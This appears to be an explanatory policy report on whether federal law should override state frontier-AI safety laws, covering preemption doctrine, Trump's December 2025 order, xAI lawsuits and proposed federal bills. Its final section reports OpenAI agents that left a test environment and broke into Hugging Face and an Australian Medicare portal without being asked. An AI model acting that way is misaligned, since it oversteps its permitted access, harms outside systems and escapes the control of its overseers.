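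- **Conflict:** A state rule gives way because a company cannot obey both it and a federal rule, or because the state rule obstructs what Congress set out to do.
- **Field:** Congress regulates a subject so completely that it leaves no room for state rules, even ones that match its own. Nuclear safety is the usual example.

Conflict and field preemption are of little use to a frontier developer today because no federal statute regulates frontier models. An AI bill would rely mostly on an express preemption clause, but even a carefully worded one would leave room for argument.

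In *Geier v. American Honda* (2000), a driver injured in a crash sued Honda for not fitting an airbag. Federal regulators had let carmakers choose among several kinds of restraint, and the statute said that meeting federal standards did not exempt a company from ordinary liability. The Supreme Court still ruled for Honda, 5–4, because a duty to install airbags would have obstructed the regulators' plan to phase in a mix of restraints. An AI developer could likewise argue that Congress had deliberately let companies choose their own testing methods, so a state could not require a particular one.

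States can also sometimes regulate for reasons that federal law leaves open to them. In 1983 the Supreme Court accepted that only the federal government could regulate the radiation safety of nuclear plants, but it let California halt new plants on economic grounds, because nobody had solved the problem of storing the waste. A state that lost the power to regulate catastrophic AI risks might look for a different reason to regulate the same models.

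A federal rule can be a floor or a ceiling. The federal minimum wage is a floor, since employers must pay at least $7.25 an hour and many states require more. Federal rules on nutrition labels are mostly a ceiling, because a state generally cannot require a label that differs from the federal one. A moratorium restricts states more than either, because it stops them from acting for a set period and need not set any federal rule instead.

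### Why an order cannot preempt by itself

The Supremacy Clause does not list executive orders among the laws that override state law, and *Medellín v. Texas* (2008) shows how this limits the president. An international court had ruled that the United States must reconsider the convictions of 51 Mexican citizens. President George W. Bush told state courts to comply, but Texas refused. The Supreme Court sided with Texas, 6–3, because neither a statute nor a treaty gave the president power to override the state's rules of criminal procedure. Bush had a stronger position than a president acting against state AI laws would have, because the United States had promised in a treaty to obey the international court.

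Trump's December 2025 order therefore relied on lawsuits, agency action and threats to withhold federal money.

### The interstate commerce argument

Opponents of state AI laws have another constitutional argument that does not require a federal statute. The Constitution gives Congress power over commerce between the states, and courts have long inferred that states may not interfere with that commerce too much, even where Congress has passed no law. This doctrine, called the dormant Commerce Clause, mainly stops a state from favoring its own businesses over those of other states.

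AI developers can argue that they train one model for the whole country, so a rule in California changes what customers get in Ohio. Pork producers made a similar argument in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023). California had banned the sale of pork from pigs born to sows kept in very small pens. Californians eat about 13% of the country's pork, and nearly all the pork they eat comes from outside the state, so farmers elsewhere bore most of the costs.

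The producers lost. All nine justices rejected the idea that a state law is automatically suspect because it has large practical effects in other states. They disagreed about a second test, under which a law fails if its burden on interstate commerce is clearly excessive compared with its local benefits. Three justices thought judges could not sensibly weigh farmers' costs against Californians' moral objections to cruelty. Four others would have let the producers try to prove their case. Six justices accepted the balancing test in some form, so challengers can still use it, though it is hard to win that way.

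A challenge under the dormant Commerce Clause would be especially hard to win against a frontier safety law. Most of the large American developers are based in California, so it would be difficult to argue that the state is protecting local firms from outsiders. The laws also mostly require documents, reports and audits, which cost little compared with training a frontier model. A law that regulated sales wholly in other states would be more vulnerable.

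### The moratorium and the defense bill

In May 2025 the House passed Trump's budget bill by one vote, including a ten-year ban on enforcing most state laws that specifically regulated AI. Senators changed the ban into a condition on new federal broadband money, partly because the procedure that protects budget bills from a filibuster allows only measures that affect spending or taxes. Under the Senate version, a state could have kept enforcing its AI laws by giving up the money.

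Senator Ted Cruz, who led the effort, negotiated a five-year version with Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican who wanted to protect state laws on children and on musicians' voices. Blackburn then withdrew her support and moved to delete the whole provision, and the Senate agreed 99–1 on July 1. Addicting Info's *Who gets to regulate AI?* attributes the defeat to objections over child safety and states' rights from both parties and from Republican governors.

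Opposition to preemption was weaker than the vote suggests. Cruz himself voted to delete the provision after the deal collapsed, and several senators who disliked a ban on state rules without federal replacements might have accepted one that included them. Most later proposals have therefore paired preemption with federal duties.

Republican leaders tried again that autumn with the annual defense bill, which attracts unrelated measures because it almost always passes. Trump publicly asked for a single federal standard in November. On December 2 the House majority leader, Steve Scalise, conceded that the defense bill would not include one. Trump signed his order against state laws nine days later.

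### What the December 2025 order set in motion

The order, the White House's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), complains of "50 discordant" state standards and gives instructions to four parts of the government:

- The Justice Department had 30 days to create a task force whose only job is to challenge state AI laws.
- The Commerce Department had 90 days, until March 11, 2026, to publish a list of "onerous" state laws. It also had to make states with such laws ineligible for part of their federal broadband money, as far as the law allowed.
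- The FTC had 90 days to explain when its ban on deceptive practices overrides state laws that make AI models alter truthful answers.
- The Federal Communications Commission had to consider a national disclosure standard for AI models that would override conflicting state laws. Its 90 days start only when Commerce publishes its list.

Trump also told every agency to consider giving discretionary grants to states with offending laws only if they signed a binding agreement not to enforce those laws while they received the money.

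The disclosure standard is the greatest potential threat to state frontier laws because those laws consist largely of disclosure rules. But Congress set up the Federal Communications Commission to regulate telephone, broadcasting and similar services, so the commission would have to persuade a court that an old communications statute lets it decide what an AI developer must publish.

The funding threat has similar problems. The broadband money at stake, perhaps $20 billion nationwide, is what remains after states have paid to build networks. Congress created the program in 2021 and did not make a state's AI laws a reason to refuse funds. In 2018 a federal appeals court ruled that Trump could not withhold grants from cities over their immigration policies without authority from Congress. A state that lost broadband money could use the same argument.

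Trump told his advisers not to propose preempting state laws on child safety, data centers or state governments' own use of AI. These exceptions apply only to proposed legislation, so the task force may still challenge state laws on those subjects. AP's *Trump tried to block state AI regulations, but some states are forging ahead* reports that the White House said it would not target laws meant to prevent fraud or to protect consumers and children, but that assurance has no legal force.

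Six months after Trump signed the order, the White House had given no sign of withholding money, and state lawmakers had introduced more AI bills than in the previous year, AP reported.

The FTC acted late, voting 2–0 on July 1 to seek comments on a draft policy statement, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026). Under the draft, a law like Colorado's original AI Act is "impliedly preempted" where it conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, replied that the FTC has no authority to preempt state law. That claim is a little too broad, because a valid FTC regulation can override a conflicting state rule. But a policy statement is not a regulation, and a judge could disagree with it.

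### The lawsuits

The attorney general set up the task force on January 9, 2026. Its founding memo, the Justice Department's *Artificial Intelligence Litigation Task Force* (2026), repeats the legal grounds in Trump's order for challenging state laws: that they interfere with interstate commerce, conflict with existing federal regulations or are "otherwise unlawful". The department relied on the "otherwise unlawful" ground in its first case.

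Elon Musk's company xAI sued Colorado on April 9 over a 2024 law on discrimination by automated systems in areas such as hiring and lending. The Justice Department (2026) moved to join the case on April 24. It argued that the law violated the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection because it required developers to prevent unintended differences between racial groups or between the sexes, while the state allowed discrimination meant to increase diversity. Addicting Info called the department's move the first federal attempt to invalidate a state AI law.

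Colorado agreed not to enforce the law against xAI until the court ruled on the company's request for an injunction, according to Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act*. On May 14, before any ruling, Governor Jared Polis signed a narrower replacement. EPIC complained that the replacement removed many safety and testing requirements. The new law takes effect on January 1, 2027, and the lawsuit was still open in October, as Mills (2026) reported in *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit*.

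The administration can fairly count Colorado's weakening of its law as a partial success, because a lawsuit can persuade legislators to weaken a law without a judge ruling on it. But industry had been pressing Colorado for changes since 2024, and the state had already postponed the law once, so it might have weakened the law anyway.

xAI's other cases have gone worse for the company. In July it challenged Minnesota's ban on tools that turn ordinary pictures into fake nudes, which carries penalties of $500,000 per violation. The Justice Department backed the company in August, as Constantin (2026) reported in *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban*. This sits awkwardly with the White House's assurance about consumers and children. On September 4 the judge refused to block the law, mainly because xAI had waited almost three months to sue, according to AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC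 v. Ellison*. The judge did not decide whether the ban violated the First Amendment, and xAI appealed.

A third case concerns a California law that makes developers disclose what is in their training data. A district judge refused to block that law too, and California has asked a federal appeals court to uphold the decision (Law360's *Calif. Tells 9th Circ. AI Disclosure Law Helps Consumers*).

None of these three cases is about a frontier safety law. The equal protection argument against Colorado would not work against a rule on biological weapons or loss of control, because such a rule has nothing to do with race or sex. The California case is the closest, because a ruling on compulsory disclosure of training data could affect how judges treat compulsory safety reports.

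### The search for a deal in 2026

Trump's order also called for draft legislation. On March 20 the White House published nonbinding recommendations for a "minimally burdensome national standard". The White House asked Congress to override state AI laws that did not fit its approach and to protect children, intellectual property and free speech.

Blackburn, who had moved to delete the moratorium, produced a large bill of her own that month, with a title abbreviated as TRUMP AMERICA AI. Its general preemption clause displaces no state law, although the full title refers to eliminating interstate chaos. The clause provides only that the bill would not override any "generally applicable law", including court-made liability rules and the regulation of particular industries. Separate sections deal with state laws on children's online safety and on liability for AI products.

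In June the White House and members of Congress discussed overriding some state AI laws in exchange for support for child safety legislation, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Preemption Talks* (2026). They had not agreed on a text. By then Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan had published their own draft, the Great American AI Act.

### The preemption clauses compared

| Proposal | State rules it would displace | Could stricter state rules survive? | How long |
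|---|---|---|---|
| House moratorium, May 2025 | Most laws that specifically regulate AI | No | 10 years |
| Great American AI Act, June 2026 | Laws that specifically regulate how developers build any AI model before deployment | No | 3 years, unless Congress renews it |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | "New substantive obligations" on developers concerning risk disclosure, outside audits or incident reports | No, within those three subjects | No end date |
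| Anthropic's draft, October 2026 | Some state laws | Depends on the rewrite | Depends on the rewrite |
| Trahan's revision, November 2026 | Weaker state rules | Yes | No end date announced |

The Great American AI Act would have overridden state laws on everything a developer does before deployment, including training and testing. It would have preserved general laws and rules about how people use a finished model. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) concluded that it could displace the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois. The override applied to models of every size, but the Act's main federal duties covered only frontier models, so the development of smaller models would have been subject to neither state AI rules nor those duties.

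The federal disclosure and audit duties would also have expired after three years. If Congress had not acted by then, developers would have lost their protection from state laws at the same time, giving both the industry and safety advocates a reason to negotiate again. The House Democratic Commission on AI nevertheless opposed the draft within hours of its release.

When Obernolte and Trahan turned the frontier rules into the FRONTIER Act, they narrowed the preemption clause to three subjects but dropped the expiry date. States could still protect minors, govern their own use of AI, regulate businesses that deploy AI and enforce general laws that do not target developers. The clause has three weaknesses.

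The word "new" could mean obligations that a state adds after Congress acts, which would leave California's existing law in force, or obligations that go beyond the federal ones. Trahan's office has listed the existing frontier laws as examples of what the clause addresses, which supports the second reading, but a judge would start with the text.

The clause also protects far more companies than the bill regulates. The House text defines an "artificial intelligence developer" as almost anyone who builds or owns a model. A state therefore could not demand a catastrophic-risk report about an efficient model trained with less than 10^26 operations, even though its developer would have no federal duties. This makes the compute threshold riskier, because states could not cover dangerous models that fall below it.

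The clause may block mild rules while allowing severe ones. It stops a state from making a developer publish its shutdown procedures or submit them to an auditor. Read literally, though, it would let the state order the developer to build a shutdown switch, because that order is not a rule about disclosure, auditing or incident reporting. To challenge the order, the developer would have to argue that it obstructed the federal scheme.

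Trahan's November revision would solve the first two problems by making the federal requirements a minimum rather than a maximum. Broadband Breakfast asked who would decide whether a state law is "more protective". A state might require more frequent audits than federal law does but accept less qualified auditors. If judges compared the laws one requirement at a time, the state's audit schedule and the federal auditor qualifications could both apply. If they compared whole laws, they would have to decide which combination was safer, a question better suited to engineers than to judges.

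Anthropic's draft would override some state laws. After Politico published the draft, the company said the wording was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it. The draft that Senators Thune, Cruz and Klobuchar were negotiating in September would also override state AI laws, though they had not published a clause to do so. A bipartisan group of 26 attorneys general asked Congress that month for federal regulation that preserves the states' ability to oversee the industry, according to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Calls on Congress to Protect Americans with Comprehensive Framework* (2026).

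### One state audit rule under four regimes

An Illinois law that Governor JB Pritzker signed in July 2026 can serve as a test case (Zimmermann, 2026, *Pritzker signs bill mandating third-party safety audits of AI models*). It requires annual independent audits of frontier developers' safety practices (Edinger, 2026, *Illinois' Landmark AI Law Sets a New Standard for Oversight*). Suppose this duty is already in force and applies to a developer called Hazel, which would also count as a large developer under the FRONTIER Act. Suppose too that any new federal law takes effect on March 1, 2027.

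Under a ten-year moratorium like the House's, Illinois could not enforce its rule until March 2037, and no federal audit requirement would replace it. Hazel might still hire an auditor because it had promised to or its customers insisted, but it could cancel the contract at any time.

The July version of the FRONTIER Act would set a ceiling on state rules. If "new" means going beyond federal law, Illinois would probably lose its audit rule on March 1, 2027, because the preemption clause has no delayed start. The federal act would not require Hazel to hire an auditor until March 1, 2028. That would leave a year in which no government could require an audit. Congress could close the gap by adding one sentence that keeps state rules in force until the federal ones begin.

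With a floor, Hazel would have to comply with both federal and Illinois law. One audit might satisfy both if it covered everything that either law required. If Illinois later required an audit every six months, that rule would remain in force and Hazel would have to pay for a second audit each year. If Illinois instead required only one audit every two years, Hazel would still need the annual federal audit.

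If Trump's December 2025 order is the only federal action, Hazel still has to follow the Illinois law. The Justice Department could sue, but it would have trouble winning. There is no federal statute on frontier audits for the Illinois rule to contradict, and *Ross* makes it difficult to argue that the rule unconstitutionally burdens interstate commerce. The government could argue that requiring Hazel to publish audit findings compels speech, but that would threaten the disclosure rules more than the audit itself. The Commerce Department could also try to withhold broadband money from Illinois, and the state could challenge that in court. Hazel would have to keep paying its auditor unless a judge blocked the Illinois law while these disputes were pending.

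## State frontier laws and the dispute over overriding them

California, New York and Illinois regulate frontier developers in almost the same way. A company can meet most of its duties in all three states with one set of documents, so the common complaint about a patchwork of conflicting rules doesn't describe these laws well. The complaint is much more accurate for state AI law as a whole, but most of that law has little to do with catastrophic risk.

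### What the three laws require

California Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in September 2025. New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act that December, after negotiating changes that brought it close to California's law. She called the result a "unified benchmark" for the leading technology states, Andrews reported. Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act passed the state House 110–0 and the Senate 52–5, according to MeriTalk SLG, and Governor JB Pritzker signed it on July 6, 2026.

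Legislators in New York and Illinois copied long passages of California's law, including its definitions of catastrophic risk and critical safety incident. In all three states, every frontier developer must publish a short report with each new model and notify the state of critical safety incidents. Large developers must also publish and follow a safety framework, summarize their risk assessments in their model reports, and tell the state about risks from models they use internally.

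The table compares the text of SB 53, as AGORA reproduces it, with the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*.

| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start date | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027, but 2028 for frameworks and audits |
| Models covered | More than 10^26 operations | Same | Same |
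| Large developer | More than $500 million in revenue in the previous year | Same | Same |
| Safety framework and model reports | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Summaries of risk from internal use | Normally every three months | Same | Same |
| Deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Deadline if death or serious injury is imminent | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Annual outside audit | No | No | Yes |
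| Whistleblower protection | Yes | No | Yes |
| Registration and fees for large developers | No | Yes, renewed every two years | Yes, renewed every year |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for each later one | Same as New York |
| Who receives incident reports | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | The state emergency agency and the attorney general |

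New York's office can write regulations and consider new reporting requirements without going back to the legislature, while California's emergency office has no comparable general power.

The Illinois auditor will check whether a developer has complied with the law's transparency rules, including the requirement that the developer follow its own framework. The developer can require the auditor to read sensitive records on the developer's premises and can forbid copying. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted version of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it. DLA Piper (2026) noted that no other American AI law requires such an audit, though Virginia has told officials to study a system of independent verifiers.

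Under all three laws, the main fines apply only to large developers, so a lab with $400 million in revenue that hid a serious incident would break the law without risking those fines.

### Enforcement so far

California's was the only state frontier AI law in force in 2026. The Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, twice accused OpenAI of breaking it, first in February over a model called GPT-5.3-Codex. The attorney general's office told Fortune (2026) that it was committed to enforcing the state's laws.

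*OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reported the second accusation, which came in September. In May OpenAI had published the framework that SB 53 requires, promising to rate each new model from one to three on four kinds of risk: hacking, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control. OpenAI released a preview of GPT-5.6 in June, the full model in July and GPT-6 Astra in September without publishing any of those ratings. The company said it was confident that it had complied, and that an older internal policy remained the foundation of its safety work. According to the Midas Project, that policy does not assess loss of control.

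OpenAI may have rated the models privately, but SB 53 also requires large developers to publish a summary of the results of assessments under their frameworks. If a court found a breach, the penalty would depend on what counts as one violation, which the law does not define. OpenAI could owe up to $3 million if each release counted as a violation, or up to $12 million if each missing rating did, and either sum would be small for a company of its size.

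Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, told Forlini, "It's totally up to them to choose what the rules are." A company that fears a penalty can therefore make its framework vaguer, as long as it publishes a justification for the change.

Neither complaint appears to have led to a penalty by mid-September. Only the attorney general, Rob Bonta, can sue for penalties under SB 53, and his office has been adding in-house AI expertise, according to The Standard's *California builds AI oversight unit and presses on xAI investigation*.

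The narrow definition of an incident has been another limit. State officials said the Hugging Face breach fell below the reporting threshold (Pho 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). In August OpenAI, which had opposed SB 53, asked the state to strengthen it (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). New York and Illinois will start with the same definition of an incident.

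### Whether three similar laws make a patchwork

Lawyers have described the Illinois law in different ways. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* that it adds to an "emerging patchwork" of state AI laws, while Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) treats it as further evidence of a common state model.

The second description is more accurate for frontier safety. A patchwork of state laws does the most damage when a company has to build one product for California and another for Illinois. None of these three laws appears to forbid what another requires, and a developer can usually comply with all of them by following the strictest.

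Illinois, New York and California set different deadlines for incident reports. Suppose a large developer learns enough at noon on a Monday in 2028 to believe that a critical safety incident has occurred, and its lawyers formally confirm this at noon on Thursday. Illinois requires the report by noon on Thursday. New York's 72 hours can run from either moment, and the text does not make clear which one controls, so the deadline could be Thursday or Sunday. California's deadline is the Tuesday 15 days after the first Monday. The developer can meet every deadline by sending all three states the same report by noon on Thursday.

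The GW Regulatory Studies Center expects many frontier developers to follow the strictest common standard wherever they operate. According to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*, OpenAI has welcomed the convergence and calls building a national standard out of matching state laws "reverse federalism".

No one seems to have published a dollar estimate of what the three laws cost developers. A well-known figure in the wider debate is a 2022 estimate by the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, that 50 different state privacy laws could cost out-of-state businesses more than $1 trillion over ten years. That figure is of little use here because privacy laws apply to a vast number of ordinary businesses, while frontier laws apply to a few developers.

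A useful estimate would separate the cost of having safety rules from the cost of having several sets of them. Suppose, using invented numbers, that Aspen spends $6 million a year on its framework, reports and audit, and that each state after the first adds $1 million for legal review, filings and fees. With three states, Aspen pays $8 million. A single federal law with the same duties would save it only the $2 million of duplication, or 0.4% of revenue for a company just above the $500 million threshold. If all 50 states passed such laws, duplication would cost $49 million, which is nearly 10% of that company's revenue but about 0.5% for a developer with $10 billion in revenue.

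So the patchwork argument describes today's frontier laws poorly but works better as a forecast. New York and Illinois divide the cost of running their programs among the large developers, and if every state did this, a handful of companies would pay for 50 offices. The laws could also diverge. New York can add requirements by regulation, and California's technology department must recommend updates to its definitions every year. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* compares bills in two more states. Michigan's would require outside audits, while Massachusetts's would only require developers to disclose whether they had used outside evaluators.

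State legislators evidently see the problem on a smaller scale. California and Illinois both bar their own cities from regulating frontier safety.

### Which bills drive the count

MultiState tracks thousands of state AI bills but finds only a handful on frontier safety in each session. If five of a session's 1,500 AI bills dealt with frontier safety, removing them would reduce the total by a third of 1%.

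Most other state AI laws cover particular products and uses, such as companion chatbots, deepfakes, software that screens job applicants, and state agencies' own use of AI. Few of them apply only to companies that train frontier models, and many apply to businesses that have never trained a model. By 2025 nearly every state had a law on deepfakes.

Some state AI laws can require companies to operate differently from one state to the next. Colorado's new law will require businesses to notify people before using automated systems in decisions about jobs, loans or housing, and to offer explanations and appeals when the decision goes against them, according to Faegre Drinker (2026). An employer with offices in 20 states may have to run its hiring differently in Colorado. Other disputes are about secrecy. xAI called California's law on training data a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime",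 according to Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025).

Overriding the three frontier laws would do nothing for the employer in Denver. Overriding everything would help it, but would also remove protections against fake nudes and biased lending software in exchange for a federal law on catastrophic risk, which is a different subject. Politicians often blur the distinction. When Trump complained of "50 discordant" state standards in his December 2025 order, California was the only state with a frontier safety law. (Hochul signed New York's eight days later.)

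### The case for a single federal rule

Supporters of preemption can argue that frontier safety is a national subject without having to show that today's state frontier laws conflict.

Rep. Lori Trahan's office made this case for the Great American AI Act in a June document. It said the three states' frontier laws would be "federalized" because standards for transparency, audits and whistleblowers "belong and can be better implemented at the federal level", according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). State attorneys general would still have helped enforce the standards. Trahan now supports a federal floor instead.

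A related objection is that one large state can set policy for everyone, including people who can't vote for its legislature. Newsom presented SB 53 as a blueprint for other states, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. In his order, Trump similarly objected to states regulating beyond their borders.

The frontier laws mainly require developers to publish information, which people in other states can also read, so this objection is weaker against them than it would be against a state law that dictated how a model must behave. New York and Illinois also chose to follow California, and Illinois went further by requiring audits.

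National security is a better argument for overriding state laws. California and Illinois have given the work to emergency managers and New York to financial regulators, none of whom are likely to know much about foreign weapons programs. The federal government has that knowledge, and CSIS notes that the federal testing body, CAISI, has agreements with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI.

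Defenders of the state laws can reply that receiving a safety framework takes less expertise than testing whether a model can help with biological weapons, and that all three states can pass incident reports to federal officials. The federal advantage also depends on funding. The June draft would have given CAISI $100 million a year, according to Zweifel-Keegan's *A view from DC*, but the FRONTIER Act that replaced it authorizes no money for its new oversight office.

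The Trump administration's main argument for overriding state laws is competition with China. In its December 2025 order, the administration described AI as a race with adversaries and argued that excessive state regulation would hold American companies back. But none of the three frontier laws requires developers to get approval before releasing a model, and the paperwork costs little compared with training one.

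A more reasonable version of the worry is that Illinois would struggle to collect a fine from a Chinese developer with no American assets, even if the developer had enough revenue to fall under the state's law. Its American rivals would have to pay. Federal officials would have the same trouble collecting, but unlike a state, they could also use trade restrictions.

Supporters of overriding state laws argue that a federal law could be tougher, which should appeal to safety advocates. Zweifel-Keegan pointed out that the June draft would have raised penalties to $1 million per violation per day, far above those in the states, and the FRONTIER Act kept that figure. A large developer that withheld an incident report for 30 days could owe $30 million, compared with $1 million in California.

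### The case for leaving the states free

Opponents of overriding state laws point out that Congress has passed no frontier safety law, so every American statute of that kind comes from a state. Bonta has warned against giving Congress exclusive authority, citing its gridlock on data protection and AI. States without a frontier law have also tried to act. At least 12 of the 15 states in a coalition that demanded answers from OpenAI over the Hugging Face breach have no such law (Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*).

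Supporters of overriding state laws can reply that the federal law would itself end Congress's inaction. This is a good argument for a bill that imposes real duties, such as the FRONTIER Act, but it does not support a moratorium.

Opponents also argue that Congress can learn from state experiments. In *Trust but Verify*, Ziosi (2026) describes the dilemma SB 53 tries to ease. Legislators who act early may lock in rules that don't work, but waiting may leave the public exposed. SB 53 lets companies design their own safeguards but requires them to disclose evidence that officials can use to write stronger rules. Some conservatives also like this approach. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the right-leaning think tank AEI, calls mandated transparency "the right starting point" for a technology that changes so quickly.

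The states have already influenced federal bills. After Newsom vetoed SB 1047, legislators in several states moved away from liability and towards transparency (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). Legislators dropped audit requirements from the California and New York bills before they became law, but Illinois kept one. The Great American AI Act appeared soon afterward with a more demanding audit requirement, and Zweifel-Keegan thought the timing was probably not a coincidence. In July, its sponsors shortened the deadline for incident reports from 15 days, as in California, to 72 hours, as in New York and Illinois.

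Congress has borrowed the states' wording but has had almost no results to study so far. The first annual summaries of incidents are due on January 1 of 2027 in California, 2028 in New York and 2029 in Illinois. The summaries will combine reports and omit names, and they may cover few incidents because the laws define the term narrowly. Comparing the three laws would also teach Congress little, because they are nearly identical. The most informative difference is Illinois's audit requirement, which begins in 2028. If Congress overrode it in 2027, nobody would learn whether the audits worked.

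The third argument is that a weak federal ceiling could leave people with less protection than they have now. Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman who runs Americans for Responsible Innovation, told Roll Call that the June draft would turn the current floor for state legislation into a federal ceiling. He called preemption a "generational mistake". Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, a safety group, praised parts of the draft but said a national standard should protect at least as much as it preempts.

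Steinhauser's test is sensible, and the July version of the FRONTIER Act partly passes it. Its penalties are higher than the states' and its definition of an incident is broader, but its threshold for a large developer would exempt some companies that California covers. A developer with $600 million in annual revenue and $800 million in AI spending over three years must publish a safety framework in California. Under the FRONTIER Act it would not have to, because it has spent less than $1 billion. If a judge decided that the framework was a form of "risk disclosure", California's requirement might be overridden too. A developer with $100 million in annual revenue and $2 billion in spending would have a federal duty to publish a framework but no state duty.

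The FRONTIER Act also lacks protection for whistleblowers, though its preemption clause is narrow enough that the California and Illinois protections would probably survive.

A ceiling that passed Steinhauser's test when enacted might still fail it later. If models became dangerous in a way Congress had not foreseen, states could not respond on the subjects Congress had closed to them and would have to wait for Congress to legislate again.

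### Compromises

A federal floor, as in Trahan's November revision, would guarantee that nobody lost protection. Companies would gain least from this compromise. Aspen would still spend its $2 million on duplicate work and would also have to file federal paperwork. However, if the federal minimum were good, other states might decide they did not need their own laws.

A time limit, like the three years in the Great American AI Act, does not guarantee that an override will end. In 1998 Congress imposed a three-year ban on state taxes on internet access, then kept extending the ban and made it permanent in 2016. In 2003 it also made permanent an expiring override of some state credit-reporting laws. But the 2003 deadline gave consumer advocates some leverage, and the act that removed it also gave Americans free annual credit reports.

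The third compromise is to override only frontier safety rules and leave chatbots, hiring and deepfakes to the states. This avoids giving up protection against one kind of harm to gain protection against another. But it does very little for most businesses, which are not frontier developers and would face the same state laws as before. It would also be difficult to separate frontier safety rules from other state laws. The June draft was supposed to cover only the development of models, but Trahan's office said it would displace California's law on training data and part of another on labelling AI-generated content. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reports that the draft drew opposition from industry, civil society and labor groups.

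Some state laws allow federal rules to replace their own. California and New York let officials accept a federal rule on incident reporting in place of the state's if it is at least roughly as strict. A developer can then follow the federal rule, though it would still have to send New York copies of its reports. Illinois would accept a federal substitute for its whole law, but only if it also required independent audits.

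This would remove some duplication without overriding state law. It could also give legal force to a voluntary federal standard, because California and New York can accept federal guidance as well as binding rules. A developer that chose the federal route and then ignored the guidance would be breaking state law. But companies cannot rely on this yet, because officials in both states are free to reject a federal rule. KPMG (2026) also found it unclear whether these clauses would do much to protect the state laws from a federal challenge.

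## How each instrument responded to the AI agent incidents of 2026

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. The company was the first to respond, pausing some of its own work. State attorneys general went to court over the incidents that fall. The federal government obtained new promises from the industry but appears to have penalized nobody.

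### The incidents, and when people learned of them

In the first incident, on June 19 Australian time, an internal OpenAI agent researching medical spending tried and failed to get non-public data from an Australian health agency. It then broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance program, and retrieved both public and non-public files. The agent lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). OpenAI later found no evidence that the agent had reached patients' records or other personal information.

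OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by August 12, after reviewing "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". On September 10, 83 days after the breach, the company emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, at an address meant for tip-offs from the public. Staff took about a day and a half to notice the message. The prime minister's office learned of the breach nine days after the email, and the public found out around September 24, when Prime Minister Anthony Albanese described it in a speech at the United Nations. *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare "unacceptable"* (Hollingworth, 2026) reported that the breach might have affected three other government systems, and that Albanese had complained to Sam Altman about the late disclosure.

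The attack on Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, became public much faster. On July 21 OpenAI acknowledged that two of its models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model, had left a test environment and broken into Hugging Face's servers (Alspach, 2026, *5 Things To Know On OpenAI Hugging Face Autonomous Hack*). Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, did not think OpenAI had meant any harm. By July 30 OpenAI had disclosed that the incident also involved four other services (Abdullahi, 2026, *Rogue OpenAI Agent Hit More Than One Target, New Disclosures Show*). OpenAI published its official report on its own failures in late August (Washenko, 2026, *OpenAI details the failures that led to Hugging Face breach*).

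Most of the AI agents' activity on American government websites fell short of intrusion. On September 25, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had used two Securities and Exchange Commission sites and Census Bureau data in unexpected ways. The information was public, and the company found no sign that the agents had used the commission's credentials or changed anything, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its models engaged with US government websites* (2026).

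Transluce found that agents apparently from OpenAI had attempted a crude hack on a website of the Education Department's civil rights office. The attempt failed, and the department found no effect on its systems. Transluce also found unwanted activity on sites belonging to the Justice Department, the Commerce Department and five states, but could not clearly attribute all of it to OpenAI.

These cases are a small sample. *Florida asks for order to halt ChatGPT development* (Walker and Lotz, 2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were investigating tens of thousands of incidents by late September. Most of those examined so far were not known to have caused real-world harm. Altman still described the Hugging Face attack that month as the most severe event OpenAI had seen.

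### OpenAI's pauses

OpenAI acted before any government told it to. Right after the Hugging Face attack, it stopped running its frontier models on research tasks in which they could execute code or use tools with internet access, then restored those tasks one by one under tighter controls. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on August 18, disclosed a longer interruption, a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on the company's latest models intended for release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold.

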